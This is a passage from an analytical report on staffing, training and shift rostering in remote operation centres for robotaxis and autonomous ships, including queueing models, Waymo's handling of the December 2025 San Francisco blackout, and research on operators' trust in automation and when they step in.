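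| | Normal | Doubled | Quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Requests per hour** | 3,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| **Operators needed on average** | 33 | 67 | 133 |
| **Requests that wait** | Almost none | 59% | Almost all |
| **Average wait** | Almost zero | 7 seconds | Keeps growing |
| **Backlog** | None | About 12 requests | Grows by about 95 a minute at first |

Doubling the requests does little harm to the vehicles, but it would keep the operators busy 95 per cent of the time, and performance tends to suffer at 70 per cent. Quadrupling the requests would exceed the operators' capacity, because 70 operators can answer only 6,300 an hour.

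At 95 a minute, the backlog would exceed the size of the fleet after about half an hour, which is impossible because a car waiting for help doesn't send another request. The formula leaves this out, so it makes the doubled case look slightly worse than it would be, and the quadrupled case needs a separate calculation. The result below assumes that cars stand still until they get an answer.

| Time since requests quadrupled | Cars standing still | Wait for a new request |
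|---|---|---|
| **5 minutes** | 430 | 3 minutes |
| **10 minutes** | 710 | 6 minutes |
| **30 minutes** | 1,240 | 11 minutes |
| **60 minutes** | 1,400 | 13 minutes |

The backlog levels off only because nearly half the fleet has stopped. If the surge ended after 30 minutes, the operators would need about 18 more minutes to clear the backlog.

The same example shows why companies pool their operators. If each of the 70 had a fixed group of 43 cars, nearly half the requests would find their operator busy, and the average wait would be about half a minute. In a pool, someone is almost always free, but that operator knows nothing about the car beforehand. Using fan-out to staff this fleet would leave it dangerously short of operators. An hour of neglect and 40 seconds of interaction give 91 cars per operator, or 33 operators for the whole fleet, and they would have no spare time to handle a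 busy minute.

Erlang C also assumes that requests arrive independently. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, study what happens when they arrive in batches. They had in mind a scheme in which a car that predicts trouble sends simulations of different outcomes to many operators at once, so that an answer is ready for whichever one happens. They note that disasters also produce large batches. If 300 cars in the illustrative fleet ask for help at the same moment on a normal day, their requests add only a tenth to that hour's work, but the last one waits about two and a half minutes.

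### What Waymo's numbers reveal

The example's 3,000 vehicles and 70 operators are figures Waymo published in February 2026. That is about 43 vehicles per operator, but the 70 include a team that handles collisions and emergency services, and some of the vehicles will be charging or parked at any given time. The request rate and the 40 seconds are invented, because the real request rates are secret. Aurora told the senator only that the frequency "varies", and May Mobility argued that such numbers could mislead without a standard definition.

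The number of cars per operator doesn't show how independent the cars are unless we also know how often they request help. If requests take 40 seconds and operators are busy 70 per cent of the time, 70 operators can serve 3,000 cars that each request help every 41 minutes. If requests take 10 seconds, which is closer to the "matter of seconds" that Waymo described, the same operators can serve 3,000 cars that each request help every ten minutes. Both centres would have about 43 cars per operator.

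Waymo's figures set an upper limit on how much help its cars get. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the company provides over 400,000 rides a week. This leaves less than two minutes of operator time per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. This staffing could not support robotaxis that, on average, needed a person for most of the journey.

### The San Francisco blackout

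On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes they also send an operator a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, explains that the company introduced this check out of caution during its early deployment, and that it had worked in smaller outages.

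Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission on 30 January. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area. Signals began to fail at around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 pm, the company started calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above normal and operators took longer to answer. Some cars waited for answers at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

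During those 11 hours, the fleet logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, under which the vehicle "cannot proceed" without outside help. The car drove on by itself after over 96 per cent of these stops, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it after the rest.

The figure of more than 1,500 counts stops, and one car could stop several times. Only 829 of Waymo's cars were in the area at any time that afternoon and evening, so the average was almost two stops per car. Many people have mistaken the figure for the number of cars that stalled. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), for example, wrote of "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at darkened intersections or in traffic lanes". Not all the stops happened at dark signals. Waymo points out that some may have been due to congestion, other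 drivers or ordinary waits behind a stationary vehicle, and that it can't always tell afterwards whether a car needed help.

The 96 per cent figure is not very reassuring either, since a car that blocked a junction for half an hour and then drove on would count as resolved. At the city supervisors' hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic. It also withheld the ratio of operators to vehicles in operation, which matters for accountability as well as for staffing calculations.

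The city's account is much worse than the company's. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, which matches Waymo's percentage, and emergency workers moved at least two of the cars themselves. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* adds that the city's emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and once waited 53 minutes on hold. Waymo attributed the slow answers to the same surge in requests, so the backlog also delayed the people trying to report its effects. Sam Cooper of Waymo told the hearing that "we did not perform well in that regard".

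### When requests have a common cause

The cars mostly coped. Waymo said they crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The company could not help so many cars at once.

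A safety check that takes operators little time when one car uses it can become a hazard when hundreds of cars use it together. On an ordinary day, cars run into difficulty independently, so busy and quiet moments roughly even out across the fleet. A blackout gives every car in the area the same reason to request help. In the illustrative fleet, 70 operators can handle 3,300 requests an hour beyond the normal 3,000. The 829 cars make up little more than a quarter of that fleet, but if all of them had been on the road together, about four extra requests an hour from each, a low rate when signals are out across a city, would have used up the spare capacity.

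Requests for help can also cause more requests, because a stopped car is an obstacle for the car behind it. Smith noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. Before trusting a car to wait safely for an answer, a centre should test what happens when several hundred cars wait at once in the same few streets.

Hiring enough operators for the worst evening isn't a realistic solution. To answer 12,000 requests an hour with delays of a few seconds, the illustrative centre would need about 140 operators, who would be busy less than a quarter of the time on a normal day. For an event that stops a whole city's cars, no plausible number would be enough. Goodall estimates that 19,072 operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States if every vehicle were automated and needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. About 147,000 vehicles are on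 the road in Boston alone at any moment. (The 397 hours come from how often Waymo's test cars in California disengaged in 2018, which may be very different from how often driverless cars ask for advice now.)

Sharing operators between cities helps with a local surge in requests. If San Francisco's traffic lights go out, Phoenix's still work, so operators who aren't needed for cars in Phoenix can help those in San Francisco. But a blackout in San Francisco can then delay an answer to a car in Phoenix. A centre could limit this by reserving some operators for the unaffected cities, and it should certainly keep separate staff for the emergency services' hotline. Cooper told the hearing that Waymo now ensures a line of communication is always open during large events.

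Waymo has also set up internal alerts for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. How much an alert helps depends on how fast someone acts on it. In the illustrative surge, a manager who reacted after five minutes would face 430 stopped cars, and one who reacted after half an hour would face 1,240.

Waymo can now tell its cars that the power is out in an area, so they cross dark junctions with fewer requests for confirmation. This addresses the cause more directly, and is probably the most effective of Waymo's changes if the same event happens again. But it removes a human check from some crossings, so the company needs good evidence that its cars judge dark junctions well without one. The change also only works for causes that someone has foreseen. A flood or an earthquake would prompt different requests, which the cars would send all at once.

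Triage changes the order in which operators answer requests. It can't reduce their total work, but it can reduce how long an ambulance waits behind a stopped car. First come, first served is a poor rule in a surge, since a car blocking a fire station matters more than one in a side street whose request came in a minute earlier. Waymo told the hearing that it had created a triage-type system for operational issues, but gave no details. Smith suggests that operators may need to free particular cars before others to undo a jam, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. He also warns, from what he has seen in the wider industry, that handling requests poorly can cause spiralling delays on top of those caused by a shortage of operators.

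If requests still arrive faster than operators can answer them, the centre has to take vehicles off the road. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Koopman thought it should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have problems, and the queueing example supports him. Parking a car that is still moving prevents a future request, but a car already stuck at a junction has to wait for an operator before it can park. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the surge began. A centre can decide faster if it sets the threshold beforehand, such as an average wait of one minute, and lets the shift manager stop the service without asking anyone.

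## Selecting, training and rostering operators

It only makes sense to let a shift manager stop the service alone, or an operator choose which car to free first, if they understand the vehicles well. A driving licence or a ship's officer's certificate shows that someone can handle a vehicle, but not that they know what its software can do unaided, how it tends to fail, or how to work out from a set of screens what is happening around the vehicle.

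### What drivers and ship's officers have yet to learn

A remote operator who suggests a path around a parked lorry should judge the road as a driver would, but should also know what the car's software will do with the suggestion. For example, if the software would catch a cyclist in the path but not a misread road sign, the operator should use the few seconds available to check the sign. This knowledge goes out of date as the system changes, and Zoox gives its operators extra training when it updates their tools or enlarges the service area.

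Remote operators also have less information than a driver in the vehicle, who can feel a flat tyre or smell smoke. Lynch (2025), in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, points out that remote ship operators lack the physical cues they would have on board, which makes them more dependent on the technology. Motional's operators receive data from the outside cameras and sensors but cannot see or hear the cabin, so they have to remember what their screens leave out.

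*CMOROC Appendix E* (Jung, Harre and colleagues, 2023), written for the European Maritime Safety Agency, lists the skills that operators of autonomous ships need. For example, a navigator who monitors ships must be able to maintain situation awareness when some sensors are missing, and take over manually in any situation. The tables grade most skills between level 2 (understanding) and level 5 (evaluating). Navigators must reach level 4 in judging whether a sensor reading is reliable, but only level 2 in understanding the limits of the automation, which means being able to explain them. That seems too low, because someone who can recite the conditions in which a collision-avoidance system works poorly may still not notice that the ship has just entered them, and will then rely on the system too much.

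Many new officers lack the skill of checking one instrument against another. Researchers at a British university put teams drawn from 75 final-year navigation cadets and a small group of working navigators on the simulated bridge of a container ship in fog off Land's End. They shifted the ship's satellite position by a further 300 metres every two minutes. The cadets and younger officers took eight minutes on average to notice, by which time the error had reached 1.2 km. The most experienced navigators noticed almost at once and needed about 15 seconds to confirm the cause and tell their team. Everyone had a radar that would have revealed the error, but some cadets who doubted the position did not know how to check it.

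The senior group was very small, and a simulated bridge only approximates a remote operation centre. The cadets may also have trusted the equipment because their own instructor had set it up. Even the experienced navigators thought they would have missed a slower drift, or one that somebody had matched with a false radar picture. Still, a remote operator has only instruments to rely on, so this weakness would probably matter more ashore than at sea.

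### Must a ship's operator be a sailor?

Jung, Harre and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres*, conclude that nearly everyone who navigates or looks after the engines remotely needs seafaring training. They broke down the work of running a coastal container ship, a ferry and a bulk carrier into tasks, discussed these with experts, and compared them with the international code that sets minimum standards for seafarers. Celestial navigation was the only skill in the code that remote navigators clearly didn't need, although medical and personal safety skills also become unnecessary if nobody is on board. System administrators could have a background in computing instead of seafaring.

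Applicants for the proposed basic course must therefore hold an officer's certificate. The course takes 600 hours over 15 weeks, and navigators spend 88 of those hours in a simulator. Trainees then complete another 15 weeks of supervised experience, in a centre and on board. Senior navigators, who take direct control of ships, need a higher certificate, a further 15-week course and eight more weeks of supervised experience.

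These are expert opinions, and nobody has tested whether people without a certificate do worse. The experts chose the length of the course partly so that it would fit into a semester and not add too much to the training that officers already have. The proposal is a reasonable place to start, but a centre shouldn't treat 15 weeks as a tested estimate of how long the job takes to learn.

Jung and colleagues also suggest giving sister ships to the same operator, because switching between ships with different equipment can lead to misjudgements. In their ferry example, four ships dock at the same time, so the centre needs four senior navigators and a fifth in reserve, however many ships one person can monitor at sea.

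The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *RO Training Descriptor* sets out a British scheme with a similar mix of approved courses, simulator work and experience in service. Such schemes have come late. Macfarlane, who manages a remote operation centre for the survey company Fugro, complains in Ocean Oculus' *Modernising competency standards for the age of autonomous shipping* that skills are always considered last when the law changes to allow new maritime technology. Neglecting skills in this way is the start of what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse of automation.

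### How road companies select and train

Six of the seven companies that wrote to Senator Markey require a driving licence, though it is disputed whether a foreign licence should count. A licence is evidence of road knowledge, but weak evidence that someone can interpret a scene from cameras. Waymo also tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition, which seems more relevant to the job. May Mobility requires experience in remote operations, and Aurora has retrained some of its former truck drivers.

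| | Before live work | Afterwards | Shifts and breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Waymo** | Lectures, shadowing, simulation, supervised use of live tools, and a test for each type of request | Monthly coaching, and recertification every six months | Typically nine hours; operators log out when tired |
| **Motional** | About 60 days in the classroom, on a closed course and on the job | Regular further training | Not disclosed |
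| **May Mobility** | Boot camp, simulations and tests, then live vehicles on private and later public roads | Reviews of logged sessions, and observation during shifts | 8 h 15 min on site, with ten minutes off per 75 worked, plus lunch |
| **Aurora** | Coursework, shadowing, assisted practice and skill assessments | Performance measures | 12 hours; length of breaks not disclosed |
| **Tesla** | Classroom and in-car training, simulated cases, and sign-off by a team lead | Random audits, with coaching for gaps in knowledge | 7.5 hours in the seat, two 15-minute breaks, plus lunch |

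The training stages look similar, but only Motional gave a total length. Its training takes 60 days, far less than the 30 weeks that Jung and colleagues propose for ship operators on top of an officer's certificate. Much of the difference is justified, because a ship's operator may have to steer the ship, while Motional's operators can't steer its vehicles.

Waymo's software gives each operator only the tools they are certified to use, and operators cannot change this. This keeps beginners away from difficult requests, but it also divides the operators into smaller groups. If one type of request made up 5% of the work in the illustrative fleet, and only four of the 70 operators handled it and did nothing else, about one in ten of those requests would have to wait. Almost none would wait if every operator could handle them. Dozens of other operators could be idle during that wait. A centre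 that certifies operators by request type should therefore check that each shift has enough operators certified for each type, as well as enough operators overall.

The companies also treat mistakes differently. Waymo immediately withdraws the operator's certification and requires remedial training. Aurora investigates how the error occurred and may change its tools or procedures. Aurora's approach is more likely to uncover abuse, such as a badly designed screen that will mislead the next operator too. Waymo's approach takes a possibly unsafe operator off live work faster, and a centre could do both.

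### Shifts, breaks and fatigue

If Tesla's operators spread their breaks evenly, they work for nearly two hours at a stretch, compared with 75 minutes at May Mobility. Neither company gave the senator any evidence for its choice. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on visual attention is a serious problem for someone monitoring a ship on the open sea, who would need a change of task well before a 75-minute break. It's much less clear that the limit applies to someone answering a steady flow of requests, who is more likely to tire from the number of decisions.

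Aurora's 12-hour shifts are the most demanding that any of the seven disclosed. Operators work days or nights, with four shifts one week and three the next. They must leave their workstations during breaks, and they can report fatigue and take time off for it without reprisal. Maritime rest rules are too permissive to help much in judging this pattern. *Autonomous ships and the operator's role in a Shore Control Centre* (Barthelsson and Sagefjord, 2017) gives the British minimum for seafarers as 10 hours' rest in any 24 and 77 in any seven days, which allows 91 hours of work a week. Aurora's operators get 120 hours off even in a four-shift week.

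Long shifts don't save many staff. Aurora's pattern of 12-hour shifts averages 42 hours a week, so covering one seat around the clock takes four people, compared with 4.2 on ordinary 40-hour weeks. It gives operators more days off and halves the number of nights each one works compared with splitting the night into two six-hour shifts. But by the last hours of a night shift, operators have been awake for a long time and are working when people are normally least alert. Two 12-hour shifts also leave no overlap for a handover unless somebody stays late. Waymo's example shifts (5 am to 2 pm, 1 pm to 10 pm and 9 pm to 6 am) overlap by an hour.

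Waymo lets tired operators log out whenever they like, and its software passes their work to someone else. This is an advantage of having a pool of operators, since someone steering a ship into port could not do the same. In a surge like San Francisco's, however, everyone who logs out lengthens the queue for the rest, so conscientious operators may keep working when they are too tired. The shift manager should probably order breaks during such surges.

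A centre can find out whether its shifts are too long by plotting operators' errors against hours worked and minutes since the last break. Waymo and May Mobility already log every interaction and check samples for quality, so they could do this. They would have to compare similar requests, because requests at 4 am may be harder or easier than those at noon.

### Skills that operators rarely use

Bainbridge warned that skills fade without practice, and for remote operators this is a greater risk with rare requests than with common ones. In the illustrative fleet, each operator answers about 43 requests an hour, so they are unlikely to forget how to do common tasks such as suggesting a path around a parked van. But if one request in 100,000 concerns a car stopped on a railway crossing, the fleet produces about 260 of these a year. Staffing 70 desks takes about 450 people, so each operator would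 handle one such request every 20 months on average. If operators are recertified every six months, about three quarters of them would handle none between one test and the next.

Operators learn and practise some skills only in training. Waymo, for example, had never used, outside training, its tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road. As Bainbridge foresaw, better software makes this problem worse by removing routine practice.

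It is hard to tell from an accident whether people have lost a skill or just failed to use it. In 2023, the ferry *Marco Polo* ran aground off Sweden after its captain and an officer relied on a faulty GPS while the ship gradually left its course. They may still have been able to fix a position by radar. If so, a habit of doing it every quarter of an hour would have helped more than extra practice.

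### Keeping those skills

One remedy is to replay real events in a simulator, as Waymo and May Mobility do. Replays are realistic and cheap, and they let every operator learn from a case that only one of them met. But a recording can't show what would have happened if the operator had answered differently, so the simulation has to react to the operator's answers. Another limitation is that May Mobility's cases come from mistakes that somebody noticed, so if an operator approved a bad path and nothing came of it, the case may never reach the simulator.

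Scheduled manual practice suits ships because an operator can steer one by hand in open water with little risk. Jung and colleagues want senior navigators to practise taking direct control of real ships under supervision. Most robotaxi operators cannot drive a car remotely (Tesla's can, as a last resort), but they could practise planning. On a small share of requests, a centre could withhold the car's proposed plan until the operator has drawn one. This would take longer, and drawing was the most tiring method in Colley and colleagues' experiment, so the practice is best kept for quiet hours.

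Training can also expose operators to failures of the automation, as the exercise with satellite drift off Land's End did. Beforehand, a quarter of the cadets were neutral or doubtful about whether training would help them deal with a cyber-attack, and several said afterwards that they had been wrong. These answers show a change of opinion, but each team met the drift only once, so nobody knows whether they would have caught a second one sooner.

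In another exercise, the same researchers jammed the ship's rudder and engine on the way into Valencia. The ship had only 160 seconds before it hit a pier. Everyone noticed the problem within seconds, but the teams hesitated for an average of 40 seconds before starting an emergency response. These operators needed practice in responding to the failure more than in noticing it.

If every simulator session in failure training contains a fault, operators will look for faults in the simulator but not at the desk, or they may start refusing good plans, which is disuse. The faults should come at unpredictable times among many ordinary cases. A centre can compare how many bad plans operators approved and how many good ones they refused before and after the training. If they approve fewer bad plans only because they refuse more good ones, the training has merely made them more suspicious.

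### A roster for one desk

May Mobility's working day is a convenient basis for a round-the-clock roster, although the company lists only daytime shifts. Three shifts of 8 hours 15 minutes cover 24 hours, with 15 minutes for each handover. Subtracting 80 minutes of breaks and one handover leaves 6 hours 40 minutes of cover per shift, so the desk needs 3.6 shifts a day.

The remaining figures are invented but ordinary. A person on a five-day week has 260 shifts a year, of which 30 go to leave and public holidays, 8 to sickness and 12 to training, recertification and simulator practice. That leaves 210 at the desk:

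$$\frac{3.6 \times 365}{210} \approx 6.3 \text{ people}$$

If a quarter of the staff leave each year and their replacements train for 60 days, the centre is paying for an average of about a quarter of a trainee at any time.

| What the roster allows for | People per desk |
|---|---|
| **Three shifts a day, five-day weeks** | 4.2 |
| **Plus breaks and handovers** | 5.1 |
| **Plus leave and sickness** | 5.9 |
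| **Plus training and practice** | 6.3 |
| **Plus trainees** | 6.5 |

A manager who budgets for 4.2 people will have to cancel breaks, leave or training to keep the desk staffed. Fractional staffing works best in a larger centre, where a sixth person on each shift can cover the breaks at five desks. In a centre with a single desk, somebody else, probably the supervisor, has to cover 80 minutes of breaks every shift.

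On the same assumptions, 70 desks need about 455 people. Jung and colleagues estimate that a centre running uncrewed ships needs at least four people per shift: a fleet supervisor, a senior navigator, a senior engineer and a system administrator. That comes to 26 people on the payroll. Supervisors for the robotaxi desks would be extra.

Cancelling all 12 training days would save about one post in twenty, but operators would lose their practice at handling rare requests. The cut is tempting because every desk would still be staffed and operators would answer ordinary requests just as fast.

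## Deciding when to rely on the vehicle

Even a well-trained operator has to decide, often many times an hour, whether to let the vehicle act or to step in. Few remote operators can switch the automation off, so in most centres this decision is the closest equivalent to what Parasuraman and Riley call "use".

### Trust and self-confidence

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray studied this choice using a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant, in an experiment described by Dzindolet and colleagues. Participants ran the plant for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of its three subsystems by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and could switch at any time. One subsystem failed from time to time under both manual and automatic control. After each session, participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in doing the job manually.

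People tended to rely on a controller when they trusted it more than their own skill, and to take manual control when the opposite was true. According to Lee and See, a statistical model of trust and self-confidence accounted for between 60 and 86 per cent of the variation in how much people relied on the automation. Part of this very good fit probably reflects habit. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) also included each person's general leaning towards manual or automatic control in the model, and participants rarely changed a subsystem's setting during a session, even after a failure.

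Self-confidence can also be badly misplaced. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, participants had more confidence in themselves than in automation that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. Dzindolet and colleagues report that 67 per cent of students in another study ignored an automated aid after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

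Misplaced confidence is a particular problem for remote operators, because many of them gained their confidence inside a vehicle. A former truck driver learned to judge gaps from a cab, with mirrors and a feel for the vehicle's movement, and may be much worse at it on a screen without realising. Local knowledge can also mislead operators. When a car's navigation aid made errors, drivers in a familiar city lost more trust in it, and relied on it less, than drivers in an unfamiliar one. An operator who knows a neighbourhood well may therefore be too quick to overrule a car that recently made a mistake there.

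### Workload, risk and the effort of deciding

Riley studied other influences on use, including workload, risk and the effort of deciding whether to use the automation. In a remote operation centre, approving a path takes one click, while drawing a better one takes time and concentration, so an operator may accept a mediocre path to avoid the effort. An operator can also intend to step in but run out of time.

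The effect of workload is less obvious. Pearson (2016) asked 126 people to choose the safest route for a military convoy when an automated tool and a human adviser disagreed. They trusted the tool less as their workload rose, and trusted the adviser more as perceived risk rose. But in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) found that 17 US Army aviators were more likely to accept a prompt to switch automation on when their workload was high. These results are compatible because Pearson measured trust and Ranes and colleagues measured behaviour. Someone too busy to do a task may hand it to a machine they don't particularly trust.

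People also differ greatly in how much they trust and rely on automation. In an experiment by Riley, pilots relied on automation more than students did, apparently because they were used to it, while the students were more confident in themselves. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) modelled how the trust of 51 people supervising a robotic system changed with the system's performance. It classed 59.2 per cent of them as "ambivalent", 32.6 per cent as "pessimistic" and 8.2 per cent as "optimistic". Two operators who see the same good and bad performance can therefore end up with quite different levels of trust.

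These differences are one reason Parasuraman and Riley thought operators' use of automation was hard to predict, and nearly three decades of further research haven't made it much easier. A manager who wants to know whether an operator relies on the vehicles too much or too little will learn more from that operator's past decisions than from a general theory.

### Calibrated trust

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that something will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. They treat reliance as a behaviour, which trust makes more likely but which also depends on workload, time pressure and self-confidence. Ranes and colleagues had aviators do four tasks at once in trials of about five minutes. Neither the aviators' general trust in automation nor their trust during the trials predicted how much they used it. The sample was small,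 so the study could have missed a modest link. Even so, a centre shouldn't assume it can infer what its operators do from a questionnaire about trust.

Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the automation's abilities overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of them distrust, which may lead to disuse. They add two further properties:

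- **Resolution** is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of ability. Suppose a car's proposed paths are right 99 per cent of the time in ordinary traffic and 80 per cent of the time at road works. An operator who trusts them almost equally in both places has poor resolution, even if their trust is about right on average.
- **Specificity** is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. An operator with high functional specificity might trust a car to steer but not to interpret a police officer's hand signals. One with high temporal specificity would trust it less as soon as heavy rain began.

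In the pasteurisation experiments, a fault in one controller did not reduce trust in similar but independent ones, so people can distrust only the faulty function when the functions are visibly separate. This is probably harder with a robotaxi, which combines perception, prediction and planning into a single proposed path. The operator sees that the path is bad but may not see which function failed.

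Trust also changes slowly. Lee and See report that a fault affects trust most immediately after it occurs, but that some of the effect lingers. When automation starts out unreliable and then improves, people trust it less than its later performance deserves. A small fault with unpredictable results can damage trust more than a large but constant one, and people will continue to rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance. Centres should therefore tell operators exactly what each software release has improved and which faults remain.

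Distrust can sustain itself because people who don't use a system rarely see it work. The problem is worse in a remote operation centre. The car never drives a path the operator has refused, so an operator who refuses good paths gets no sign of the mistake. The centre could run refused paths in a simulator and show operators how those paths would have turned out.

### A rule for relying or stepping in

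Dzindolet and colleagues' definition of misuse and disuse by rational choice leads to a simple rule. Let $p_v$ be the probability that the vehicle is wrong, $p_o$ the probability that the operator would be wrong, $L$ the loss if a wrong decision goes ahead, and $c$ the cost of stepping in. The operator should rely on the vehicle if

$$p_v L < p_o L + c$$

Suppose an error causes a loss of 1,000, in any unit, and stepping in always adds a loss of 5. If the vehicle is wrong 2 per cent of the time and the operator would be wrong 1 per cent of the time, the expected loss is 20 from relying on the vehicle and 15 from stepping in, so the operator should step in. If a poor camera view raises the operator's error probability to 3 per cent, the expected loss from stepping in rises to 35, and the operator should rely on the vehicle.

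| Situation | Expected cost of relying | Expected cost of stepping in | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear view** | 20 | 10 + 5 = 15 | Step in |
| **Poor camera view** | 20 | 30 + 5 = 35 | Rely |
| **Clear view, busy centre (stepping in costs 15)** | 20 | 10 + 15 = 25 | Rely |
| **Clear view, minor loss (100 instead of 1,000)** | 2 | 1 + 5 = 6 | Rely |

The right choice can therefore change with distance. A person who should overrule the vehicle when sitting in it with a clear view should not do so from a desk with a dirty camera. The busy centre also favours relying on the vehicle, because time spent on one car delays the others. In the last row, the operator is still the better judge, but the possible loss is too small to justify the effort of intervening.

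Stepping in is worthwhile only if the operator's advantage over the vehicle, $p_v - p_o$, exceeds $c/L$, which is half a percentage point in the original example. Trust is the operator's estimate of the vehicle's reliability, and self-confidence is their estimate of their own. Both estimates need to be accurate, because an operator who judges the vehicle perfectly but doesn't realise how little the camera shows will still step in when they shouldn't.

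The vehicle's error probability must be specific to the current situation. A car may get only one manoeuvre in 10,000 wrong overall but one in 50 when it requests help, because it does so mainly in situations that are difficult for its software. The operator's error probability should include only mistakes that the software's checks would miss. If one kind of mistake could kill someone and the other only causes a delay, each needs its own loss value.

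The rule also leaves out the option of keeping the vehicle stopped while the operator gets a better view or sends someone to look. If the loss from waiting is 8 in the poor-view example, waiting is better than both relying on the vehicle (20) and stepping in (35). The loss may be large if the vehicle is stopped in a live traffic lane.

Operators can't work this out in the few seconds a request allows, so managers should do it beforehand for each type of request and quality of view, and give operators a default. With a poor view, for example, the default might be to approve the car's path unless the operator can name something wrong with it. Managers need a lot of data to set these defaults. To distinguish an operator error rate of 1 per cent from one of 3 per cent with the usual statistical confidence, a centre would need about 770 test cases in each condition. With only a hundred in each,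 it would see about one error in the first and three in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### How people supervise robots in practice

Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, ran an experiment with known payoffs, so we can check whether people followed the rule. Eleven college students supervised a simulated robot that collected items from grocery shelves, while keeping a cursor inside a moving ball. When the robot tried to collect an item, the students could let it continue or interrupt and fetch the item themselves with a joystick. The robot succeeded in 96 per cent of easy trials and 75 per cent of hard ones, where something blocked its direct path.

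A success earned three points, a failure lost four, and an interruption earned nothing. Letting the robot continue in a hard trial was therefore worth an average of

$$0.75 \times 3 - 0.25 \times 4 = 1.25 \text{ points}$$

Interrupting was the wrong choice unless the student could see that that particular attempt was going badly. The students interrupted at a rate of 0.095, compared with 0.173 in an earlier study by the same group that had no second task. People with less to do apparently interfered more. Giving remote operators extra work might therefore reduce disuse, but it would also make them more likely to miss a real failure.

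The students rated their trust after every trial, and Mangalindan and Srivastava fitted a simple equation to the ratings:

$$\text{trust after} = 0.92 \times \text{trust before} + b$$

In hard trials, $b$ was 0.78 if the robot succeeded, 0.52 if it asked for help, −0.43 if it failed and −0.12 if the student interrupted. A student's trust of 7.5 would therefore drop to about 6.5 after one failure and need five successes in a row to recover. An interruption would lower it from 7.5 to about 6.8, although the robot hadn't failed. The student may have interrupted because something looked wrong, but they never found out whether the robot would have succeeded.

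The team earned one point if the robot asked for help, slightly less than the 1.25 it could expect from an uninterrupted attempt. If only these points mattered, the robot should ask whenever the student is less than 80 per cent likely to let it continue. Mangalindan and Srivastava designed a more elaborate policy that also accounted for trust and the second task. They tested it on five people, who interrupted 16 times in total, compared with 23 times when the robot always tried by itself. Their median score rose from 57 to 65.75. These results are promising but not conclusive, because the sample was so small.

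Experience seems to make people more patient. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and could help it once in each by placing points for it to drive to. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced participants, who gave the robot more time to solve its own problems. The analysis seems to treat each person's four missions as independent, which would overstate the certainty of this difference. The robot was also bound to get stuck in every tunnel, so the experiment can't show how often novices would interrupt one that was about to recover. A centre could still look for the same pattern when training new operators.

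Experience with automation does not guarantee good judgement about its reliability. The aviators tested by Ranes and colleagues had flown for nearly 2,200 hours on average, yet they used automation about as much when it was 70 per cent reliable as when it was 90 per cent. Five minutes may have been too short for them to notice the difference. Using the automation improved their scores by about one point for every extra 10 per cent of the time it was on, but they didn't find the work any easier. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators were still checking what it did.

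The robot can also make part of the decision. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot on 134 simulated missions to predict how much progress it would make alone and with a person's help. It learned to ask when help was likely to be useful. The learned method produced fewer unnecessary alerts and more efficient exploration than a simpler system that sent an alert whenever the robot had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new in 10 seconds. It also helped novices without making experts perform worse.

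Like the reliance rule, this method compares what the robot and the person would each achieve. But the method learns from how much of the tunnel the robot explores, which is easy to measure after every intervention. A robotaxi would have to learn from rare and serious mistakes, and a method that rewarded only progress could train it to favour operators who let it proceed without careful checks.

### Displays that improve reliance and displays that only raise trust

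Companies can show operators the vehicle's planned path, its confidence in that path or an explanation of what it is doing. This information might help operators decide when to rely on the vehicle, but it might also just make them trust it more. Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". In some of the experiments they review, more realistic images made people trust and follow a system that pointed out targets. Pilots were also more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures, although neither the realism nor the pictures improved the advice.

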